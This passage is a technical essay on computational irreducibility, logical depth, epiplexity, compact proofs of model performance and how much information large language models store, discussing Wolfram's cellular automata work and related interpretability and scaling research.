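|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

The middle cell's next values are 1, 0 and 0, and the sequence has no apparent pattern. Finding its value at step 1,000 by running the rule takes about 500,000 updates, even if we skip the cells that can't affect the answer. Nobody knows a general method that takes much less work.

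Rule 90 also takes eight bits, but it has a shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If the first row contains a single 1, every second cell in the row at step *t* is 0, and we can number the others from 0 to *t*. Cell *k* is 1 exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in *k* is also 1 in *t*. Step 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, so cell 8 (binary 1000) is 1 and cell 1 is 0. Finding either value takes ten digit comparisons instead of hundreds of thousands of cell updates.

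Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut, which would make it computationally irreducible. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram recalls Rule 30 as one of his first surprises, because the other simplest automata had all seemed to behave regularly. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he argues that irreducibility matters for science because scientists usually assumed that finding a system's underlying rules would give them a fairly easy way to predict its behaviour.

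Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he infers that no observer can systematically jump ahead of such a system, since the observer's own computations are no more powerful. The principle is a hypothesis, though, and irreducibility is very hard to prove for a particular program. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram writes that, except in special cases, whether a faster program exists has "proved fiendishly difficult to answer". Even for Rule 30, the evidence that it is irreducible is mainly that nobody has found a shortcut.

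### Logical depth

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation needed to produce an object from a short description. An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces it. More exactly, it is the shortest running time among all programs that produce the object and are at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. The definition allows these extra bits because a program one bit longer might run a thousand times faster.

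A million alternating bits and a million coin flips both have low depth, because the shortest program for each prints its output straight away. A short program can produce the first million cells in Rule 30's middle column, but the obvious one makes about half a trillion updates. A program that contains all million bits would be fast but not short. The sequence is deep if no short program is much faster than the obvious one.

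Random typing is as likely to produce the eight bits of Rule 30 as those of Rule 90. A bias towards short descriptions therefore doesn't favour Rule 90, the one with a shortcut, so simplicity bias alone isn't enough to answer Wolfram's objection.

Studying only the behaviour of a short mechanism can also lead to a wrong explanation of it. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram examines Turing machines, devices that read and write symbols on a tape. There are about four billion machines with four internal states and two symbols, so 32 bits are enough to specify one. One of them adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Someone who had tested it only on 0 to 62 would have had a short and convincing explanation, that it always adds 1, which is false.

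Other short machines are easy to explain. Seventeen two-state machines correctly add 1 to every number, and Wolfram generated formal proofs of this for each of the three classes they fall into. Premise 5 is therefore true of some short programs and apparently false of others, so the argument depends on which kind training finds.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

In experiments in 2024, Wolfram replaced the neural network with a rule array. This is a grid in which each row follows from the row above, as in a cellular automaton, but each position can use either of two rules. The choices of rule serve as the weights. To train an array, Wolfram switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

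In one task, the pattern that grows from a single 1 had to die out after exactly 50 steps. Different runs found different solutions, most of them complicated and without a recognisable method. A person can solve the task by placing one copy of the second rule correctly, but training usually missed that solution. In another task, an array learned a numerical function in 50,000 mutations, again without any visible plan.

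His most direct evidence against premise 5 comes from a smaller case. The table of Rule 30 is a function of three bits, and Wolfram looked for arrays that compute it using only the operations AND and XOR (which gives 1 if its two inputs differ). There are two arrays of the smallest possible size, and neither has any obvious structure. He also built one by hand from the formula

left XOR middle XOR right XOR (middle AND right)

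A reader can follow this array step by step, but it is considerably larger than the smallest arrays, and larger than those Wolfram found by mutation. He notes the same pattern in sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. In these cases the smaller mechanism is harder to understand, whether or not it is irreducible.

Wolfram concludes that training selects from the enormous variety of complicated behaviour that simple rules already produce. He compares this to building a wall from found stones instead of making bricks to fit. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available. He also thinks irreducibility makes training possible, because the effects of changes are random enough that some change nearly always leads out of a dead end.

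From this Wolfram infers a trade-off between power and understandability. A system that people can understand has to be computationally reducible, so it can't use the full range of computation. He thinks it unlikely that machine learning could have succeeded as it has under that constraint. He concedes that reducible ways to do the same tasks might have existed, but in his experiments training used processes that he expects to be irreducible, even when the task was very simple.

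### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram holds that every irreducible system still contains pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects of its behaviour that people can predict with limited work. His main example is the laws of physics. With a gas law, people can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules.

*Towards a Theory of Bugs* includes a clearer case, a three-colour cellular automaton in which a block of *n* coloured cells seems always to end up as a block of 2*n*. The pattern in between looks random, and the time the doubling takes varies irregularly with *n*. But Wolfram found a short argument that the doubling never fails. The edge of the irregular region can stay where it is or move inwards, but never outwards. It could stop for good only if all the cells inside took on one particular colour, which never happens under this rule. The edge therefore keeps moving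 inwards until the irregular region is gone.

This argument guarantees the result without predicting the pattern along the way. An explanation of a neural network could work similarly. To be sure that a model will never reveal a password, for example, we need to show that none of its computations can produce it, but we don't need to predict everything else the model writes. Wolfram questions whether the pockets of regularity in trained networks concern anything people care about. The smooth curves that loss follows during training are one such regularity, but we may learn nothing from them about how a network processes information.

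Wolfram's later work makes the exception larger. In *What's Special about Life?*, a November 2025 essay, he evolved four-colour cellular automata that used the same rule everywhere. One goal was to produce three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps, and a successful run took about 4,000 mutations. The patterns were irregular early on, but the final one had an almost completely simple structure. Their compressed size, measured with ordinary software, rose at first and then settled at a lower value. Averages over many runs showed the same peak.

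Wolfram calls the result mechanoidal behaviour, in which recognisable small mechanisms work together, usually with some irregularity left between them. He found it for many goals, provided the goal was computationally simple and evolution ran long enough. In a further test, the goal was for the colours to occur equally often, and he kept only mutations that still worked after small disturbances to the pattern. The solutions that met this goal exactly were often simple. Looser goals left more disorder. Most of the automata that had evolved to die out after exactly 50 steps still seemed to work for no obvious reason.

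This substantially qualifies the 2024 essay, which found no identifiable mechanism even in successful arrays. It also resembles the training of the modular addition network, which memorised its examples before learning a compact algorithm. But the later automata have only 64 entries in their rule, so they have far less room for disorder than a rule array or a neural network. It is also unclear whether predicting text counts as a simple goal, because the instruction "predict the next word" is short but the text contains billions of facts.

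Wolfram hasn't extended the qualification to neural networks. In July 2026, *Towards a Theory of Bugs* still said that machine learning almost never constructs an understandable mechanism. *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (Wolfram, 2026) is more cautious about language models, saying only that we don't yet scientifically understand how they represent the ideas in the papers and books they learn from.

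### What the rule arrays leave open

Wolfram expects the trained arrays to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. His evidence is mainly that pictures of them look complicated and that he can find no method in them. A complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Some of his own Turing machines add 1 in what he first describes as almost absurdly complex ways, but a compressed picture of their steps shows a regular nested pattern. The network that multiplies modulo 113 also looked disordered until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order.

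It also isn't clear what irreducibility means for a system of fixed size. For Rule 30, it is a claim about how the work of predicting the output grows with the number of steps. A trained array that computes a function of three bits has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can predict its output from a table with eight rows. His larger examples are also predictable on the inputs he trained them for, because he chose the target function himself. But there is no short account of why that arrangement of rules produces the target.

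The difficulty is more serious for inputs unlike the training examples. Wolfram ran the trained array on every possible starting row. Among the rows that produced output, the most common results were the function's two values. But he found no simple way to tell which rows gave which value, and small changes to a row often switched the result. If large networks behave similarly, a good account of what a network does on familiar inputs may be of little use for unfamiliar ones.

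The training method could matter too. Random mutation with a yes-or-no test is a much cruder search than gradient descent. Wolfram also tried making whichever single change helped most at each step, which is closer to gradient descent. On the task of surviving for a set number of steps, this took a slow but orderly path from a uniform array to a solution, but it soon got stuck when the task was to learn a function. Gradient descent might therefore find more orderly solutions than mutation does, but his results don't show that it would.

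He did train some ordinary networks by the usual method, and their internal values looked just as hard to follow. But these networks had about 100 parameters, which he reports was close to the smallest size that worked. A network with no spare capacity has to use every part for several purposes. The addition network, whose algorithm researchers could read, had far more parameters than it needed. Most large models have ample capacity for some tasks and very little for others, so neither example is a reliable guide to them.

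### Computing in one pass or many

A natural reply to Wolfram is that a neural network can't run a long irreducible process, because one pass through it has a fixed number of steps. A network with 100 layers performs 100 layers of computation whether the question is easy or hard, so it can't follow Rule 30 for a million steps in one pass unless there is a shortcut. Wolfram partly agrees. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he says that networks approximate what people do off the top of their heads, such as telling a cat from a dog, and that language models can't run code "in their brains" any more than people can.

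This limits the depth of what a single pass can compute, but it doesn't make the pass understandable. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, and a few layers can be enough to hide any pattern. Modern ciphers, for example, scramble their input beyond recognition in ten to twenty rounds.

The reply is even weaker for models that write out their reasoning. Such a model reads all the tokens it has written before producing the next one, so a 10,000-token answer from a 100-layer network involves a million layers of computation in sequence. The model can write down Rule 30 one row at a time, just as a transformer can compute parity by writing down the running result. It can also call a separate program to do the computation. The written steps make part of the computation visible, which may help people follow it, but if the process is irreducible, the record will be about as long as the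 process.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Arguments about whether a network is explainable often stall because nobody has defined what counts as an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured explanations of a network by turning them into proofs that its accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed value close to the true accuracy.

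One study trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their mechanism is simple. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the model copies whatever gets the most attention. If the inputs are 61, 60, 60 and 60, the 61 still gets slightly more than half of the attention.

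One can prove a model's accuracy without explaining how it works by running it on all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) inputs. Gross and colleagues shortened this proof by showing that if the model is right on the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences with more. They shortened it again by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about which of them was present.

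| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about the model's structure. For the first proof, this is one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 17 million inputs.

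The explanation made the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. Making the proof a further 16 times shorter lost another 25 points. A shorter proof has to replace parts of the model with simpler ones and allow for the worst possible effect of the difference. The lost points therefore show how much the explanation leaves out.

Assuming the worst case for each part of a model separately can lower the accuracy that a proof guarantees. Suppose two parts add 10 and 0 to the same score on one input, and 0 and 10 on another, so the total is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. If we understand that both parts depend on the same input, we can move the shared variation into one of them before finding the minimum, and the proof guarantees 10. When Gross and colleagues left out a correction of this kind,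 the 70.2% in the table fell to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations.

The paper also tests whether more accurate explanations give better guarantees. Some of its proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 models than for others. For models that fit this assumption better, the proofs tended to guarantee a higher accuracy at the same length. In the clearest case, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation in guarantees between models.

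The proofs test the kind of explanation that Wolfram thinks is generally unavailable. They don't directly contradict irreducibility, because they save work across many inputs and irreducibility is about the work of a single run. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* describes a proof as a way to use a pocket of reducibility, and argues that proofs about an irreducible process must get longer as they cover more of its steps. The network that picked the largest of four numbers had a large pocket of reducibility, and it covered what people wanted to know. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any method, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It also lists later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use them.

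### Errors without structure

Part of even this small network was hard to compress. Its attention scores come from a product of several matrices, each close to a much simpler one. Replacing the final product with a simple matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

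If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for 100. Multiplication makes this worse, because each stage can enlarge the errors from the previous one. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoids the problem but gives up the saving. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. This may be the best measured counterpart to Wolfram's claim that a network can simply happen to work.

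But most of what an explanation leaves out may not matter. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, the models' average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. An explanation of how the network works can therefore ignore that part, but a guarantee requires bounding its effect on every input. The researchers suggest that future work could accept arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

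Premise 5 is more plausible in this weaker form. People may be able to explain a network's main mechanism and show that the remainder rarely matters, even if they can't prove that it never does. That may be enough to explain a model's common mistakes, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous one. The method is also unproven on larger models, since these transformers had one layer and lacked the blocks of ReLU-like neurons that make up much of an ordinary language model.

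### How hard it is to find an explanation

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it may take too long. A common goal is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a given behaviour. A network with only 100 connections has 2<sup>100</sup> possible circuits, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many to try. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the search as computationally intractable "in its naive form". *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves that basic questions about circuits are infeasible to answer even approximately.

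A standard construction shows why it can be hard to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a network. A small ReLU network can take a set of yes-or-no choices and output 1 if they meet every condition in a list of logical conditions, and 0 otherwise. If no choices meet all the conditions, the output is always 0, and a circuit with no connections reproduces it. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore reveal whether any given list of conditions can be met, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case.

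These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network, but not one that works on most of the networks that training produces. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are manageable in practice. For example, Wolfram found his smallest rule arrays by turning the search into a problem of this same logical kind, and he calls the procedure fairly efficient. Finding weights that fit a set of examples is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually succeeds.

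Simplicity bias gives some reason to think that trained networks are easier to analyse than the worst case, because a network that encodes a hard logical puzzle needs very particular weights, which random draws would almost never produce. This suggests only that such networks are rare. It doesn't show that the rest are easy to analyse, and it doesn't apply to a network that someone has deliberately altered to hide part of its behaviour. Nobody has proved that ordinary training avoids the hard cases. Researchers have found circuits for particular tasks in trained models, but they usually chose tasks that looked tractable and accepted approximate answers.

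## Why a learner with limited compute may need a longer program

Premise 3 assumes that training data follow short rules. One argument for this is that the laws of physics seem to be short, and every photograph and text comes from a world that obeys them. With unlimited computing time, this would be a strong argument. If a program *f* turns a starting state *x* into data, then

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

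for some constant *c*, so the data need hardly more bits than the laws and the starting state together. But no network can predict the next word of a newspaper article by simulating the atoms in the journalist's brain. It needs a description that it can use in the time available, and that description may be much longer.

### Description length with a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, from January 2026, defines description length for a learner with limited time. Let *X* be data of *n* bits from some random source. A program *P* qualifies if it can do two things within *T*(*n*) steps: generate samples from a probability distribution, and calculate the probability of any given data. The best program, *P*\*, is the qualifying one that minimises

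|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. The minimum is the time-bounded description length, which has two parts:

*S*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = |*P*\*|  and  *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) = E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

The epiplexity, *S*<sub>*T*</sub>, measures the structure a learner can find within the time limit. The time-bounded entropy, *H*<sub>*T*</sub>, measures what still looks random. A million coin flips have an entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million alternating bits have very little entropy or epiplexity.

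The time limit matters for data that only look random, such as a million bits that a secure generator produces from a 256-bit seed. These bits have a short description, but the paper proves that for any learner whose running time grows only as a power of *n*, they have almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. For such a learner, the deterministic generator has therefore created information.

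That information is all random. The paper also proves that some data have an epiplexity of at least order log *n*, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist, though this hasn't been proved. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so the theorem guarantees very little structure, and the evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

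### Three rules of equal length

The researchers trained transformers on three cellular automata, each with an eight-bit rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the network had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows, using the requential code of Qiu and colleagues for epiplexity.

| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
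|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | low | low |
| 30 | copies its left neighbour, but reverses the value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | almost none | maximal |
| 54 | changes its value if at least one neighbour is 1 | high | medium |

Under Rule 15, the 48 bit flips cancel out, so the final row is the first row moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. On Rule 30 they made no progress, and on Rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly as they used more compute.

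Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that keep their shape as they move. *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54* (Martínez and Adamatzky, 2014) catalogues four basic kinds, along with "glider guns" that emit them and many types of collision. A network that recognises gliders can predict roughly where they will end up without working through every step. The researchers who trained the networks think they learned something like this, but they infer it from the loss and the code length, not from looking inside the networks.

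The measurements don't quite match the formal definition, which allows any program that meets the time limit. Running a rule directly for all the test data takes about 5 billion cell updates (100 million cells times 48 steps), while a transformer with a million parameters needs about 200 trillion operations to evaluate the same data. With that many operations allowed, the best program for each rule is probably a few lines of code that apply it 48 times, which would have low epiplexity and leave nothing random. The experiment instead measured the best description among transformers that predict the final row directly. The definition can be restricted to such transformers, but the limit then comes from how a transformer computes rather than from the total amount of computation.

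Other results fit this reading. When the researchers ran Rule 30 for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the outcome perfectly. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), transformers predicted the next row almost perfectly but struggled when they had to skip two or three rows. Whether Rule 30 looks random to a network depends on how far ahead the network has to predict.

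The researchers also let some networks output intermediate rows in a test that ran Rule 54 for 64 steps. At low compute, predicting the final row directly gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain budget, networks that output every fourth row suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself. Outputting one row in eight, or fewer, gave no advantage.

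This is the clearest evidence that limited compute can force a learner to use a longer program, since the networks switched to the shorter one as soon as they had enough compute to run it. The researchers expect such drops to be rare for natural data, where simulating the underlying laws will still take far too much compute.

### Gliders and the definition of emergence

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. Its best-known glider has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, anyone who knows this can work out where the glider will be after 4,000 steps without simulating them.

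On a crowded grid, gliders collide with each other and with other patterns. A learner without enough compute to run the simulation needs a program that recognises many kinds of pattern and specifies how fast each one moves and what happens when they meet. That program takes far more bits than the rule, and a larger grid has room for more kinds of pattern.

The paper bases its definition of emergence on this idea. It compares two learners, one with much less time than the other. Both need programs of about the same length to predict a single step of a system, but the learner with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and this difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. The paper calls a system that meets these conditions "epiplexity-emergent".

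The researchers have not proved that the Game of Life is emergent in this sense, and they expect a proof to be difficult. They offer the Rule 54 experiment as evidence that some systems are emergent. But that experiment used only one row size, so it can't show that the difference keeps growing as the row gets longer.

### Working backwards from the data

A learner may also need a longer program because predicting data can be harder than producing it. The paper quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name in a murder mystery, a reader has to work it out from the clues, while the author could pick a culprit and then write the clues to fit.

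To test this, the researchers ran Rule 30 for four steps on random rows of 32 cells. They hid the first *h* cells of the starting row, with *h* from 0 to 5, and trained a network to predict the final row one cell at a time. The total loss settled at *h* bits per row, the lowest possible, because 2<sup>*h*</sup> starting rows fit the visible cells.

The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, *h*, as expected if the network tries every possible starting row and rules out those that conflict with the cells revealed so far. Five hidden cells leave 32 candidates, and 20 would leave about a million. Epiplexity also rose with *h*, although the program that makes the data only applies a rule and deletes a few bits.

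In an easier version, the data were sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one, and the researchers hid part of the table from the network. The network had to look up the probabilities it could see and estimate the rest by counting what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the network saw only part of the table than when it saw all or none of it. The program that generated the sequences does no counting, so the network learned a method that program did not contain.

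The researchers conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predicting program can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more time. If they are right, data that follow short laws may still need long models. They haven't proved the conjecture, and the experiments cover only a few small cases.

### The same chess games in two orders

The total information in two objects doesn't depend on which comes first for a learner with unlimited time, but it can for a learner with limited time. Suppose a text contains two large prime numbers and their product. Predicting the product from the primes takes one multiplication, but predicting the primes from the product means factoring it, which may be infeasible. The paper proves that for suitable one-way functions, putting the output before the input increases the total time-bounded entropy by more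 than any fixed multiple of log *n*.

That theorem is about randomness. To test whether the order also affects structure, the researchers trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess. Some networks were trained on the moves followed by the final board, and others on the board followed by the moves. Finding the final board only requires playing through the moves, but reconstructing a game from its final board is much harder. At larger compute budgets, the board-first order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. At small budgets the two orders did not differ, probably because the networks had learned only simple statistics that both orders share.

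The researchers then fine-tuned networks with 10 million parameters on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples for each. Both kinds of network did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first network was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The researchers take this as a sign that it learned more about chess positions. However, each example in that task starts with a board, as the board-first training data did, so the advantage may come partly from the familiar format.

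### What AlphaZero had to learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short. A short program can also play perfectly by examining every possible continuation and picking the move with the best guaranteed result, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero instead combines a limited search with a network of tens of millions of parameters.

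AlphaZero's network has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the game's rules, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. But reproducing it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips, so a player with less time has to store the trained network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* doesn't measure how many bits this storage takes, and the number of parameters gives only a loose upper limit, so AlphaZero illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

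Researchers have, however, identified some of what the network learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple linear formulas could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, often more accurately than from the board itself. Early in training, the network's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and the freedom of pieces to move became important later. But the formulas recovered the concepts only partially, and a correlation of this kind doesn't prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

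AlphaZero also seems to have learned things that human players had not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for concepts that were missing from human games. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters studied examples of such concepts and then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The study shows that some of AlphaZero's new knowledge can be taught, but we can't estimate how much from it, because it was small and the researchers had kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples.

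### Explaining the extra length

The learned description of natural data can be very long. The paper gives a formula, based on how the loss of language models falls with more data, for the epiplexity a very large network would find. With the paper's constants for text, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure and 2.7 trillion bits of unpredictable detail. The formula uses the area under the loss curve, which usually gives a figure several times too high. But even a tenth of 90 billion bits would be far more than is needed to write down the laws of physics.

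A longer description can still explain more than a short one. A catalogue of Rule 54's gliders and collisions is longer than the eight bits that define the rule, but it helps people see where a glider will be in a thousand steps, which the eight bits don't. The catalogue describes what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, and people can name its entries.

Physicists and computer scientists already look for descriptions of this kind. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* describes a method that finds the regular background in an automaton's pattern and treats breaks in that background as particles. In Rule 18's background, every second cell is 0 and the cells in between can have any value. The particles are hard to see by eye, but once the method has found the background, a short table can list them and their interactions.

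If networks store regularities like these, the extra length consists of parts we could name in an explanation. But high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this. The proof that high-epiplexity data exist uses data from a cipher-like function with a fixed secret key. A program can predict the data by storing the key, which helps with every prediction but is just a string of random bits.

Also, more structure is not always more useful. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) studies an approximation of epiplexity that researchers can use as a training goal for image networks. It proves that two networks can have the same score even if one's internal features allow perfect classification and the other's allow only guessing.

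Epiplexity also doesn't distinguish rules from facts. Both add to it if they come up often enough in the data, so some of the 90 billion bits could be regularities that make many predictions easier to explain, and others could be entries in a long list of facts.

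## Whether the bias survives in the largest models

The clearest measurements of simplicity bias come from networks with seven input bits. Premise 6 depends on the earlier results carrying over to the largest language models, which have more than a trillion parameters and train on trillions of tokens. The amount of data matters as well as the size of the network, because a learner with a fixed preference for simplicity should learn more complex functions as it sees more examples.

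### More data can pay for a longer rule

Describing labels with a rule takes bits to state the rule and bits to specify whatever it fails to predict, as in the definition of epiplexity. Suppose rule A takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits per example to specify, while rule B takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.4. For 1,000 examples, A takes 600 bits in total and B takes 10,400. But B takes 0.1 fewer bits per example, which offsets its extra 9,900 bits after 99,000 examples. For a million examples, B takes 410,000 bits and A takes 500,100.

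By this measure, even very long rules can be worth having in a language model. Over 15 trillion training tokens, a rule that saves one bit on one token in a million saves 15 million bits, so it is worth having even if it takes 14 million bits to state.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks make this trade. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and each image contained three clues. The real clue was the digit's shape. The digit's colour and a small watermark also tended to match the label, but a network could use the watermark only by memorising a list of random patterns.

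To estimate the code length for each clue, they trained separate networks on data in which only that clue was informative and measured the prequential code. At each amount of data, a network should rely on the clue with the shortest total code length. They then trained networks on all the clues together, shuffled one clue at a time across the test images, and used the drop in accuracy to estimate how much the network relied on that clue.

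The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In a version with informative watermarks, they relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more data. That switch required more data when the list of patterns was longer. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

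The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because a clue's prequential code length mostly reflects how many examples a network needs to learn it. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each clue alone predicts which one they use when both are available. It used small images with cleanly separated clues, and even there the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden change. Still, it supports the general point that simplicity bias sets no fixed limit on the length of what a network learns. With more data, the networks in the watermark version learned a rule that includes a list of arbitrary patterns instead of one that people would use themselves.

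### Information grows more slowly than size

If models and data grow together, the description should get longer, but perhaps more slowly than the model does. Finzi and colleagues, in the same paper as their generalization theorem, estimated how much information compute-optimal Pythia models take in during training. They used the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and fitted this formula for a model with *N* parameters:

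information ≈ 6 × 10<sup>5</sup> × *N*<sup>0.5</sup> bits

| Parameters | Estimated information | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 19 billion bits | 19 |
| 22.5 billion | 90 billion bits | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 600 billion bits | 0.6 |

In the middle row, the estimate drops below the size of a file with 4 bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues put this crossover at about 20 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another. For a trillion parameters, the formula gives 75 gigabytes, compared with 500 for the 4-bit file.

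The growth is slow because the model learns less from each additional token. In the scaling law they use, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as *D*<sup>−0.37</sup> for *D* training tokens, so the area grows as *D*<sup>0.63</sup>. Ten times as much data gives about four times as much information, while compute-optimal training also makes the model ten times larger.

The fitted exponent has an error of ±0.1, which greatly affects an extrapolation to a trillion parameters. Changing only the exponent, from 0.5 to 0.6, gives 9.5 bits per parameter at that size, more than the 4-bit file uses. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because a steeper line would still have to pass through the measured models. If we instead keep the estimate for a billion-parameter model fixed, exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.3 and 1.2 bits per parameter at a trillion parameters, or 38 and 150 gigabytes.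 The theoretical exponent of 0.63 gives about 1.5 bits per parameter.

A larger worry is that the fit covers only Pythia models, which have at most 12 billion parameters. Throughout that range, the estimate is longer than the 4-bit file. So the claim that large models contain less information than their size suggests depends on extending the fitted line about eightyfold. The area under the loss curve is also not a rigorous limit. But the requential code takes about 1 bit per parameter on models that researchers have trained, which makes the extrapolation more believable.

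### Models trained for much longer

Compute-optimal training is no longer typical. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama-3-8B trained it on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. As a model of fixed size keeps learning, its unused capacity should shrink.

Kumar and colleagues studied 465 small language models and found that rounding the weights raised the loss by an amount that grew roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, more training made the rounded model worse even though the original kept improving. They suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it.

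*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) found a similar trend in over 1,500 rounded snapshots of Pythia models. Its formula predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits will lose 0.2 nats per token after about 17 trillion training tokens. It also predicts severe damage at 2 or 3 bits after 100 trillion tokens.

Networks can partly adapt to rounding if it happens during training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 268 runs that tested this. With 4-bit weights, the extra loss from rounding rose by an average of 43% as the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and fell by 51% as the models grew from 74 million to 594 million parameters.

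These fitted formulas imply the following changes in the loss from rounding:

| Formula | 10 times the tokens | 10 times the parameters | 10 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, rounding after training | × 3.4 | × 0.59 | × 2.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, rounding during training | × 1.4 | × 0.44 | × 0.63 |

The last column corresponds to compute-optimal growth, where the two formulas differ even on whether the loss from rounding rises or falls. In Kumar's formula, the effects of tokens and parameters roughly cancel. Finzi and colleagues found that this loss fell as compute-optimal Pythia models grew, while the formula from Ouyang and colleagues, also based on Pythia models, implies that it rises. None of these trends can be extrapolated to a trillion parameters with much confidence.

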